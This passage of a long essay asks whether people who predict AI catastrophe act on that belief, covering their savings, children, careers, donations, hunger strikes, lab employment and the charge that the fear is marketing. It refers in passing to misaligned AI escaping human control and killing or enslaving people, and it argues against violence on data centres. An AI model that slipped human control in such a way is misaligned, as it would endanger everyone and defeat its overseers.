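| Born now, 10% risk over the decade | 89% to age ten |
| Born now, 50% risk over the decade | 50% to age ten |
| Born in 1800 | about 50% to age five |

So a parent who accepts Hubinger's estimate can expect a baby to have a much better chance of surviving than one born in 1800, and a parent who puts the risk at 50% can expect about the same chance. The child facing a 50% risk from AI would still live through more of its first ten years on average, about seven compared with perhaps six, because many of the deaths in 1800 came in infancy.

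Another commenter pointed out that AI, by contrast, would kill all of a family's children together. If each of five children has a separate 50% chance of dying, the parents have about a 3% chance of losing them all. With a 50% risk of extinction, the chance of losing them all is 50%. The parents would die too, so nobody would be left to grieve or have more children. Parents in 1800 also had little reliable contraception and often needed their children's labour. Their behaviour shows that people can raise families under a terrible risk, but not that these parents had weighed the risk and found it acceptable.

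### Surveys of fear and family plans

Parents who don't work on AI now have this fear too. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder coming across the apocalyptic warnings as she walked home from dropping her children off at elementary school. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is rising among young adults. But many young adults worry about jobs, and no survey seems to have asked people both how likely they think AI catastrophe is and whether they plan to have children.

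Researchers have asked more often about climate change than about AI. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children. The Pew Research Center got a lower figure in 2024 with a different question. It asked American adults without children whether each of ten possible reasons for not having them was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. Among those under fifty who were unlikely to have children, 26% said the environment was a major reason, compared with 38% for the state of the world and 57% for just not wanting to. *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (Cohen, 2026) concludes from the survey that personal preference dominates.

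Even the 26% probably overstates the effect of climate worry, because a person who doesn't want children anyway can call the environment a major reason. Neither survey followed people to find out whether those who worried had fewer children than they otherwise would have.

Plans and births often differ for other reasons too. *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the U.S.?* (Bradley, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) compared women of different generations at the same age. The desire for children had fallen dramatically, but only in the youngest generation, while medical difficulty in having them had increased in every generation since the baby boomers. A falling birth rate among young people who fear AI could therefore have causes unrelated to AI.

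### What a critic can infer

Whether someone has a child depends mostly on things that have little to do with AI. Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026) surveyed nearly 8,000 American adults for *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*. Never-married people aged 25 to 34 without children thought that a good relationship, a good career, ample money and owning a home would each add much more to their life satisfaction than children would. They expected children to reduce their life satisfaction if they didn't have a good relationship. Religious people were much more interested in having children. If a critic knows only that S is childless, the lack of a partner is a more likely explanation than an expectation of dying in an AI catastrophe.

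Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of people who anticipate the catastrophe have a child, compared with 70% of those who only profess to anticipate it. If S is equally likely to be in either group, having a child lowers the probability that S anticipates the catastrophe from 50% to 46%, and not having one raises it to 57%. In the savings example, not saving raised it to 75%.

This may still be too generous to the critic. Fear of extinction should reduce saving unless the person also expects AI to bring high returns or poverty, but it could make someone who wants a family start one sooner. The true figure might then be 75% rather than 60%, and a birth would be slight evidence *for* anticipation. People can also adjust their saving every month as their estimates change, whereas having a child is a yes-or-no decision that usually requires a partner's agreement.

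A change of plan is more informative when it follows a change in the forecast, as it did for the person who gave up on having a second child. A critic could infer more if Bloom's professor had a child than if Hubinger did, because at 99% the professor should expect to die before the hard early years were over. But the professor could still reply, as Wise does, that a few happy years are better than none.

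## Careers, donations, protest and the question of violence

Emptying a pension or staying childless does not make an AI catastrophe less likely. People who think humanity can still avoid one can also work, donate or campaign to prevent it. These efforts are often better evidence of what they expect than unusual spending is, because most people would enjoy an expensive holiday whatever they thought about AI.

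Aella, a sex worker who researches fetishes, spoke to Rob Price for the feature that Huxiu reprinted in Chinese. She said she likes throwing weird parties and wants to throw wilder ones because everyone is going to die anyway. She might well throw them even if she thought AI harmless. She also takes more sleeping pills than she used to, although she worries about dementia. The pills are better evidence than the parties that she acts on her prediction, because she would have to live with any dementia if no catastrophe came.

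How much of their savings people have reason to spend now depends on how likely they think catastrophe is, but the case for working to prevent it depends on how much people can change that probability. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely and that nobody can change those odds has strong reason to spend their savings but no reason to campaign. Someone who puts the chance at 5% has little reason to spend their pension early, but may have good reason to change careers if they think a few thousand people could lower it to 4%.

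Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of people who anticipate the catastrophe change careers because of it, compared with 2% of those who only profess to anticipate it. If someone is equally likely to be in either group, a career change raises the probability that they anticipate the catastrophe from 50% to 83%. Not changing careers lowers it only to 48%, because nearly everyone in both groups keeps the career they have. Effort can therefore be good evidence of belief even though its absence is almost no evidence against it.

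### A Fields medallist changes careers

After winning the Fields Medal in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced at a press conference that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Rieger, 2026) reports that he made the move because he thinks a machine learning laboratory is the best place for him to work on AI safety. He was giving up research in which he was among the best in the world. The podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the medal, describes him as grieving over the decision, and Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* ("The future of mathematics") reports that he drew harsh criticism for it.

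However, Tsimerman took leave from Toronto and can go back (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). He may also have had less to lose by leaving mathematics than another researcher would. *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) portrays him as someone who loves solving hard problems before anyone else does. He gave up mathematics competitions as a teenager after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, since he had nothing left to win. The Fields Medal left him in a similar position, and he now expects AI to surpass mathematicians at their work within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears they would be training for a career that may not exist.

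All of this explains why Tsimerman might leave mathematics, but he was already worried about extinction in 2025, when he and Andrew Critch published a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem Tsimerman had tried to solve himself. Huxiu's *刚拿完菲尔兹奖，他扭头加盟OpenAI* (2026) ("He'd only just won the Fields Medal when he joined OpenAI") treats that result as the immediate trigger for his move. The result may have hurried him out of mathematics, but it can't be the source of his fear of AI.

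In September, Tsimerman announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bring up to thirty mathematicians to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will skip academic peer review when it needs to publish quickly. Tsimerman also said the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped" by someone who made superintelligence safe before it opened. That is surprising from someone who has spent his life trying to be first. It is easy to say, but it is what one would expect if he wants the problem solved more than he wants the credit.

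### More than eight million lives

Gowers sits on the institute's advisory panel, although he is less worried than Tsimerman. He accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. His estimate that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they cut the risk by 0.1% comes from multiplying that cut by the world's population of about 8.3 billion:

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million

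Here 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians instead cut a 10% risk by a thousandth, to 9.99%, they would save 830,000 lives in expectation. The calculation also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone as equal in value to saving 8.3 million people for certain, which not everybody accepts. It leaves out future generations, and counting them would give a much larger number.

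Most of the uncertainty is about how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Tsimerman thinks something like an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term. He still wants mathematicians to help because he thinks everyone's help is needed.

A career change is poor evidence that someone's p(doom) is high, because the expected number of lives saved depends on how much the work lowers the risk. Lowering it from 50% to 49.9% saves as many lives in expectation as lowering it from 3% to 2.9%. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI might kill everyone* urges readers to donate and to consider high-impact careers, although its writer puts the chance of doom at only a few percent. The estimate does limit how much good anyone can do, since nobody can lower the risk by more than its full amount. A commenter on the post guesses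 that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about one in ten million, in which case removing it entirely would save only about 830 lives in expectation.

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. On that basis, Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Reducing that risk by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion for the United States alone.

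Tsimerman's institute has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder associated with the effective altruism movement. If a life is worth $10 million, the institute has to save only one life in expectation to justify this money, which means lowering the probability of extinction by about one in eight billion. Almost any project that helps at all would pass this test. But a project could also raise the risk by one in eight billion, for example by teaching AI companies something that makes their models more powerful, and nobody could detect a change of that size in either direction. People who work on AI safety therefore need a reason to think their work helps, in addition to the large number of lives at stake.

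Jones also points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. People made those sacrifices together, and one household that stayed at home while everyone else went out would not have stopped the pandemic. This might explain why someone who sees a 10% risk from AI doesn't give up at least as much. They could want the whole country to spend 4% of its income on AI safety and still see little point in spending 4% of their own.

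### Students and donors

In the autumn of 2022, Joshua Clymer decided to take a year off from Columbia University, where he was in his second year of mathematics and computer science. He spent part of it at the Center for AI Safety, and told Marketplace in 2023 that he didn't think he would go back to Columbia. His officemate had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so fast.

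Clymer wanted to help prevent a catastrophe, but he also expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades. He asked a friend who was still studying whether he had seen GPT-4, and told him, "You're not going to have a computer science job." Someone who expects a degree to lose its value soon gives up little by abandoning it. But Clymer took his year off months before OpenAI released GPT-4, so that model can't have been his original reason.

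Henry, the pseudonymous researcher who is building a shelter against an engineered pandemic, has given up more. He works at a small laboratory that focuses on safety, and has vowed not to date so that he can devote himself to the cause. Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, the English original of Price's feature, reports that he donates a significant part of his income to AI safety. The Chinese version gives the share as a third. He told Price that many people would look back on the next two years and wonder why they hadn't quit their jobs to try something that mattered.

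A person's career and donations can also show that they are acting on a prediction when their savings do not. The forum user who sought counselling after coming to expect powerful AI much sooner kept saving for retirement, but reports in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* moving to a career in AI and giving only to projects that reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

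### What pay, company and automation can explain

People who work on AI safety can now earn a good salary and win the respect of colleagues who share their fears. According to Huxiu's report on Tsimerman, senior scientists at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $1.5 million a year in total pay, compared with $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. If these ranges are roughly right, a professor who moves to such a company can expect to earn more.

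People who join a community worried about AI may also take up safety work partly because all their friends do it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, told Price that many clever, like-minded people in the Bay Area live and work together and follow similar forums and podcasts. He thinks that once they are immersed in an extreme view of AI, they find it hard to step back from it.

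These attractions make a career change weaker evidence that someone anticipates the catastrophe. In the example above, 10% of those who anticipate it changed careers, as did 2% of those who only profess to anticipate it. If pay and friendship lead another 6% of each group to change careers, the figures become 16% and 8%. A career change then raises the probability that someone anticipates the catastrophe from 50% to 67%, instead of to 83%.

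Mathematicians also leave universities for AI companies without claiming to prevent a catastrophe. Ken Ono left the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI tools to check proofs. Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* reports that his salary is similar to his old one and that he owns shares in the company, which investors have valued at $1.6 billion. A critic who knew only that Ono and Tsimerman had both left mathematics departments for AI companies within a year couldn't tell which of them feared extinction.

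As with savings, reporters seek out the people who have changed their lives, and nobody seems to have counted how many others with the same estimates have kept their old careers.

Some sacrifices are harder to explain by self-interest. A good salary may explain why Henry took his job, but not why he gives a third of it away. Fear of losing the job to automation would be a reason to save the money. He can't win much public admiration for giving it, because he asked Price not to use his real name, though his friends may know what he gives. His vow not to date brings him no money and probably little comfort.

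Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise published their donations under their own names, so they could have wanted admiration. But they were already giving away half of their income, which would have impressed most people, so wanting admiration doesn't explain why they gave so much more in 2025.

Even a large sacrifice may come from belief in belief. A person who believes that good people take AI risk seriously could give away a third of their income out of duty, without expecting a catastrophe. Henry's shelter helps to rule this out in his case, because loyalty to a cause is no reason to store three years of food.

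### Whether a believer would attack data centres

Some critics expect much more extreme action from anyone who believes the warnings. Goedecke came across people who thought real believers would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop them from living normally, because they would be dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) asked why researchers who believe such things don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls".

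When B is an attack, the argument from behaviour assumes that if everyone's life is at stake, almost anything that lowers the risk must be worth doing. But S's estimate of the risk implies B only if S also thinks that an attack would lower the risk, and that it would be right to attack if it did. A person can reject either of these and keep the same p(doom). The critic takes S's nonviolence as evidence that S doesn't believe the estimate, but S's other opinions explain it at least as well.

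Most people who fear AI have good reason to think that violence wouldn't lower the risk. As Goedecke points out, nobody can destroy every data centre in the world. If one company lost some of its computers, its competitors and laboratories in other countries would carry on. An attack would therefore barely change the probability of extinction, but it could injure or kill people.

Violence could easily make things worse. Those who want governments to slow AI down need the support of voters, officials and the laboratories' own staff. In July 2026, employees of frontier laboratories published an open letter asking the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development, which Tsimerman welcomed. An attack would make employees like these targets and associate their request with terrorism. It would also give politicians an excuse to treat anyone who warned about AI as a threat, and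 companies an excuse to become more secretive. Being right about a danger doesn't make someone a good judge of what will reduce it. Some critics of the environmental movement, for instance, argue that its opposition to nuclear power made climate change worse.

These replies are practical, and a person who gives only these can still be asked what they would do if violence worked. Most moral views would still rule it out, because they forbid killing or injuring innocent people even for a very good end. Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. She refuses, and nobody concludes that she doubts the five will die. Someone can likewise have a high p(doom), which is an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, and still believe that violence to prevent it is wrong.

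Someone who judges acts purely by their expected results can't use the surgeon's answer so easily. But they have to count all the results, including the injuries and the backlash, and allow for the chance that they have misjudged the danger. They also have to consider what would happen if everyone who felt certain of a coming disaster reasoned this way, since many such people have been wrong.

The absence of violence is very weak evidence that people who predict the catastrophe don't anticipate it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of those who anticipate it would carry out an attack, and that none of those who only profess to anticipate it would. Learning that someone has never carried out an attack then lowers the probability that they anticipate the catastrophe from 50% to 49.9975%. For the evidence to be strong, the critic would have to assume that a large share of sincere believers are willing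 to kill, which is not true of people who believe in other grave dangers.

### Treaties, air strikes and hunger strikes

Nate Soares, who thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left, wants governments to act. Gioino quotes him as saying he does everything he can to stop the catastrophe. On the podcast where he discussed his savings, he referred to "On Living in an Atomic Age", a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis. Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb is going to destroy us all, we should spend our time until then doing sensible, human things such as working, reading, bathing the children or playing tennis, instead of huddling together and thinking about bombs. Several of Price's interviewees quoted the passage to explain how they live.

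Soares changed Lewis's ending to "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." Lewis's advice suits a reader who can do nothing about the bomb, but Soares thinks people can still do something about AI and that a sensible life includes trying. Both men would tell a frightened person not to cower, so an observer can't tell whether someone playing tennis has given up, never believed the prediction, or wrote to a senator that morning.

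Soares accepts some uses of force, but he wants states to carry them out. He argues that nations should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and he can imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if people there were trying to build a superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. He compared such strikes with the American strikes on uranium enrichment sites in Iran.

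This may alarm a reader, and some objections to private violence also apply here, since people would die in the strikes and Soares could be wrong. But unlike a private attacker, a government can announce a rule in advance, negotiate a treaty, inspect the sites and leave alone those who comply. A private attacker also can't stop development everywhere else. Soares's position also answers critics who suspect he avoids violence because he doesn't take his own prediction seriously, since he has followed it to a conclusion that makes him look extreme, while still preferring treaties.

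Others have protested by putting only themselves at risk. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. That month, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi wanted the company to commit to halting work on frontier models if the other laboratories did the same. He ended his strike after about a week for health reasons.

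Nobody goes on hunger strike outside an office for money. The strikers did get attention, which some people enjoy, but a protest needs attention to work, so this is weak evidence that they were insincere. A stronger objection is that people have also gone on hunger strike over injustices that threatened nobody's life. A hunger strike shows how strongly the striker objects to what a company is doing, but less clearly what the striker expects to happen. Trazzi's demand is slightly better evidence of what he expected, because he asked for a halt on the condition that competitors also halted. That condition makes sense for someone who has thought about whether one company's restraint would lower the risk.

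Refusing to protest doesn't show disbelief either. Holly Elmore, the executive director of the protest group PauseAI, told Price that AI had contributed to her divorce from Ronny Fernandez. She thinks organizing the public against the big laboratories is the only workable way forward, and he did not support this. She felt she couldn't continue the work if they stayed together, though she said the marriage had many other problems. Fernandez told Price that shaming people and dividing them into friends and enemies has a poor record of changing policy. But he also said there is a good chance that AI smarter than humans will kill almost everyone within decades, or do something worse.

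## Working at a laboratory while fearing what it builds

Some of the people who work in the offices that the hunger strikers picketed share the strikers' fear. The argument from behaviour seems to apply easily to them. If a believer would refuse to help build something that may kill everyone, then nobody who works at a frontier laboratory and puts the chance of that at 10% or more is acting as a believer would. In September 2026, three people who know the laboratories well and fear what they are building each made a different choice about where to work.

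### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...". He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though The Next Web notes that he did not accuse either of faking it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that anyone under pressure to race ends up cutting corners.

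Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. In the reply, which Zeteo reproduces, he gave his estimate of more than 10% and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. (*Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to.) Hubinger did not resign, and Zeteo remarked that making such a plan sounds like his own job.

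On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also joined the committee that, according to the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. He wrote that if humanity builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

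A 15% chance over three years implies a constant annual hazard of 5.4%, about five times the 1.05% implied by the lower end of Hubinger's estimate. Part of the gap arises because the two estimates concern different events, and people might survive a loss of control. One of the two forecasters took up a new post at a laboratory that week, but nobody could have worked out which one from these numbers.

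Coxon gave up the most. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees have to stay for six to keep any of their shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Few people would give up shares in a company that was about to go public unless they objected strongly to what it was doing. As with the hunger strikes, his decision is better evidence of how strongly he objects than of what he expects to happen.

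Even Dario Amodei, whose company Coxon had just accused, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". The two men may agree about how dangerous AI is, but they disagree about whether a careful company makes it less dangerous. That is also a question of fact, so the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) isn't quite right to conclude that they never disagreed about the facts.

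### The case for staying

Goedecke explains why someone who fears superintelligence might still want to build it. Many researchers with this fear think that an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, and that humanity can't survive in the long run without such help. Many also expect the first AI that can really improve itself to pull so far ahead that it could stop every rival project. A researcher who believes all this, and who thinks they know how to build a safe AI, should dread someone else finishing first, and that fear gives them a reason to join a laboratory and work hard.

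Amodei makes a similar case for a whole company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the right choices can make the risks very small. So when he gives a 25% chance that things go really badly, he is describing a danger he thinks his company can reduce.

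Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its competitors, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for good habits to spread, but the only evidence for it is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence.

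In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Many people who stay at laboratories expect someone to build superintelligence whatever they do and would rather it were someone careful, so they don't think they are choosing between a dangerous world and a safe one.

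Wanting to study the strongest models gives safety researchers a more specific reason to stay. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to address the risks of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The company that builds a model can study it before anyone else and controls how others train and use it. This reason to stay gets weaker as outsiders gain access. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, so researchers may soon be able to do some of this work without joining a company that builds the models.

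The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a cautious case for working at an AI laboratory when he moved to Anthropic. He thought that working there might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, partly because he could help design the character of Claude, the company's AI. He wasn't confident of this, but he thought it plausible enough to be worth learning more first-hand. Someone who takes a job on those terms should be willing to leave if they discover they were wrong.

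Coxon thinks people's reasons for working at a laboratory differ between companies. In the thread that *Gambling with our lives* recounts, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, some OpenAI employees work there because they don't anticipate a catastrophe, while Anthropic employees are motivated by the one they fear. Coxon knew Anthropic for only four months, but his account is a reason not to treat employment at a laboratory as the same evidence of belief at every company.

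### The case for leaving

People who think they are making AI safer may be speeding up its arrival. In a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that nobody had done more to speed up the AI race than the people who warn about AI. Torres compared them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. The investor Jaan Tallinn called advanced AI by far the biggest risk of the century, but he invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. DeepMind's founders got their first large investment, $1.85 million from Peter Thiel, after speaking at a conference series that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded.

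This history is a good reason to distrust their judgement about what reduces the risk, but a weaker reason to doubt that they feared it. Someone who funds a careful laboratory and finds that they have started a race has misjudged the consequences, and people do that even with things they sincerely dread.

Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to pull the others upwards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Each additional competitor also gives the others another rival to fear. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

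Another argument for staying is that someone will build dangerous AI anyway. If OpenAI would build it without a particular researcher, that researcher does little harm by staying, but humanity would also lose little if they left. To have a reason to stay for humanity's sake, they must also believe that the work will go better with them than with their replacement. Elon Musk made the argument without this step. He said that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realized it was happening "whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

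The claim also becomes true partly because so many people believe it. If a thousand researchers each keep working because the other 999 will, the work gets done, even if they would all prefer that nobody did it. Coxon ended his thread by asking his former colleagues whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

Money and friendships can distort how people judge whether to work at a laboratory. An employee who decides that the company does more harm than good may have to give up a large salary, valuable shares and the respect of colleagues, so they have a strong incentive to find a flaw in the argument for leaving. Hubinger warned readers about this in an earlier comment, writing that Anthropic was "very good, but I work at Anthropic, so take that as you will". Critics face similar pressure, since someone well known for opposing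 the laboratories would lose friends by joining one.

A resignation may also do some good by publicizing the warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days, and that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within roughly 48 hours. A very similar announcement by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about one million. Someone deciding whether to resign therefore can't know whether the world will listen, and Coxon could hardly have predicted an audience a hundred times the size of Sharma's. Lichtenberg also notes that the number of views doesn't make the warning any more credible.

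### What the job tests

Suppose an employee puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 20% and thinks her work lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. By the calculation that Gowers used for mathematicians, she saves about 830,000 lives in expectation. If her work instead raises the risk by the same amount, it causes as many deaths in expectation. As with other career choices, the 20% makes no difference to either figure. Her choice should depend on the *sign* of her marginal effect, meaning whether her work lowers the risk or raises it. Two employees who disagree about the sign should make opposite choices even if they have the same p(doom). If they agree about it, they should make the same choice even if one thinks the danger is ten times greater.

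Hardly anyone can be sure of the sign. The table shows what an employee should expect if she allows for being wrong. (All the figures are invented.)

| Chance that her work lowers the risk | Reduction if it does | Increase if it doesn't | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 points | 0.01 points | 166,000 saved |
| 50% | 0.01 points | 0.01 points | none either way |
| 60% | 0.01 points | 0.02 points | 166,000 lost |

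In the last row, she is probably helping but should still leave, because she would do twice as much harm if she were wrong.

Whether working at a laboratory does good or harm also depends on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, while Hubinger looks for ways they go wrong and Christiano oversees the people who decide what is safe. All three could have made these choices while agreeing about how dangerous AI is, and even about which laboratory jobs do harm. But it isn't obvious whether safety work does good or harm either. At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as alignment research, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use.

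A similar calculation applies to a company. Suppose there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a careful company builds superintelligence first and a 30% chance if a careless one does. With a 40% chance that the careful company wins, the overall risk is

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%

If the careful company shut down, the risk would be 30%. Its existence therefore lowers the risk by six percentage points, provided that it doesn't make anyone hurry. If the extra competition adds more than six points, the world would be better off without the company. Someone at Anthropic and someone who has just left could both accept the 15%, the 30% and the 40%, but disagree about whether the competition adds more than six points.

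An extremely high estimate, like that of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does weaken the case for a careful company to build, however. If the chance of catastrophe is 95% with a careful company and 99% with a careless one, the same calculation gives 97.4%, so the careful company lowers the risk by only 1.6 points. Even a little extra haste could cancel that out. Working at a laboratory is therefore some evidence that a person doesn't share Soares's view of what happens if anyone builds superintelligence, but hardly any evidence that they don't hold a belief like Hubinger's.

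### The missing mood

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this reasoning explains what the heads of laboratories do. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book, lists several other explanations, including that the engineers and chief executives "don't really quite believe what they're saying". Yudkowsky and Soares write that what people say in public, what they tell themselves in private and what their brains anticipate can "come unglued". The two are among the most pessimistic people in the field, and their charge against the companies is the same one that sceptics bring against those who warn about AI.

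Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is a remark Sam Altman made in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. He said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies. They doubt that someone who said this was picturing his friends dead, and guess that such a speaker had heard the arguments and didn't want to look stupid by ignoring them, while the joke made him sound unworried. They also suspect that, by calling AI a threat to the world, a talented executive at the time could attract tens of millions of dollars from funders who perhaps believed it more sincerely.

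They find no grief, horror or desperate wish to do something in the remark. They borrow the term "missing mood" from Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet against Yudkowsky. Caplan asks what mood a reasonable person would be in if they held a certain view, and compares it with the mood of the people who do hold it. A reasonable supporter of a war, for example, would feel sorrow about the innocent people it would kill. If the war's supporters are cheerful, Caplan trusts their reasoning less.

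But calm is common among people who do seem to expect a catastrophe. Aella throws parties, and several of Rob Price's other interviewees quoted C. S. Lewis on playing tennis. Yudkowsky observed in 2006 that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer will discuss human extinction "with perfect calm". If nearly everyone is calm about extinction, we can learn little about a chief executive from their calm. Yudkowsky could reply that hardly any of these people really anticipate extinction. In that case the charge applies to most people who talk about the risk, not just to the laboratories.

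A person may also feel no grief because they don't think the outcome would be so bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asked an audience to imagine AIs taking over and killing us all, and then to consider whether it is "so bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. Most people would find this view appalling, but someone who holds it could fully expect extinction and keep working without inconsistency.

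Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people in the field have got used to the danger. They write that bridge engineers aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10% to 25%, which is at least 10,000 times higher, and added that this leaves a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. They compare this to anaesthetists, who for decades accepted death rates a hundred times higher than today's because those rates looked good beside the rest of surgery. Those doctors knew that patients died but had come to see the rate as normal, and a chief executive who sincerely believes in the risk from AI could do the same.

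In 2025 they complained that laboratory staff excuse themselves by saying that China would otherwise build superintelligence first. They argued that someone who thought both outcomes would be horrible would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. In September 2026, Amodei proposed, as the last of three steps, that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI. By that test, his proposal is some evidence that he means what he says, though it would be better evidence if he had pressed the point. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, complains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Amodei's November essay mentions international coordination only sparingly.

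Coxon claims that senior people express more fear in private than in the press. This doesn't answer the charge, because it only shows what they say. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking what they anticipate, and people can frighten one another in private without changing what they expect to happen to their own children.

### The suspicion that the fear is marketing

Other critics think the companies have invented or exaggerated the danger, which can make their products seem more valuable. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

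In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of men so brilliant that nobody else can understand what they create. He thinks the danger is part of the myth, because only a genius could build something so deadly. He writes that the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he does not quite accuse them of lying. If he is right, they might have belief in belief without clearly expecting disaster.

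Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and his loss of shares supports that claim. Goedecke answers the marketing accusation by pointing out that Yudkowsky was publishing papers about AI destroying humanity by 2008 at the latest, when the idea sounded like science fiction and no company could have used it to sell anything. Goedecke thinks people who have spelled out the same belief for two decades have earned the right to be treated as sincere.

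The history is strong evidence about Yudkowsky, who doesn't sell AI, but weaker evidence about a laboratory founded in 2015 or later. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the funders, the warning could already attract money by then, even though the public had not yet heard of it. A company can also profit from a fear that its staff sincerely feel. Anthropic's managers might let Hubinger speak freely because they respect him, because they think it helps the company's reputation, or both, but their reasons would not affect his sincerity.

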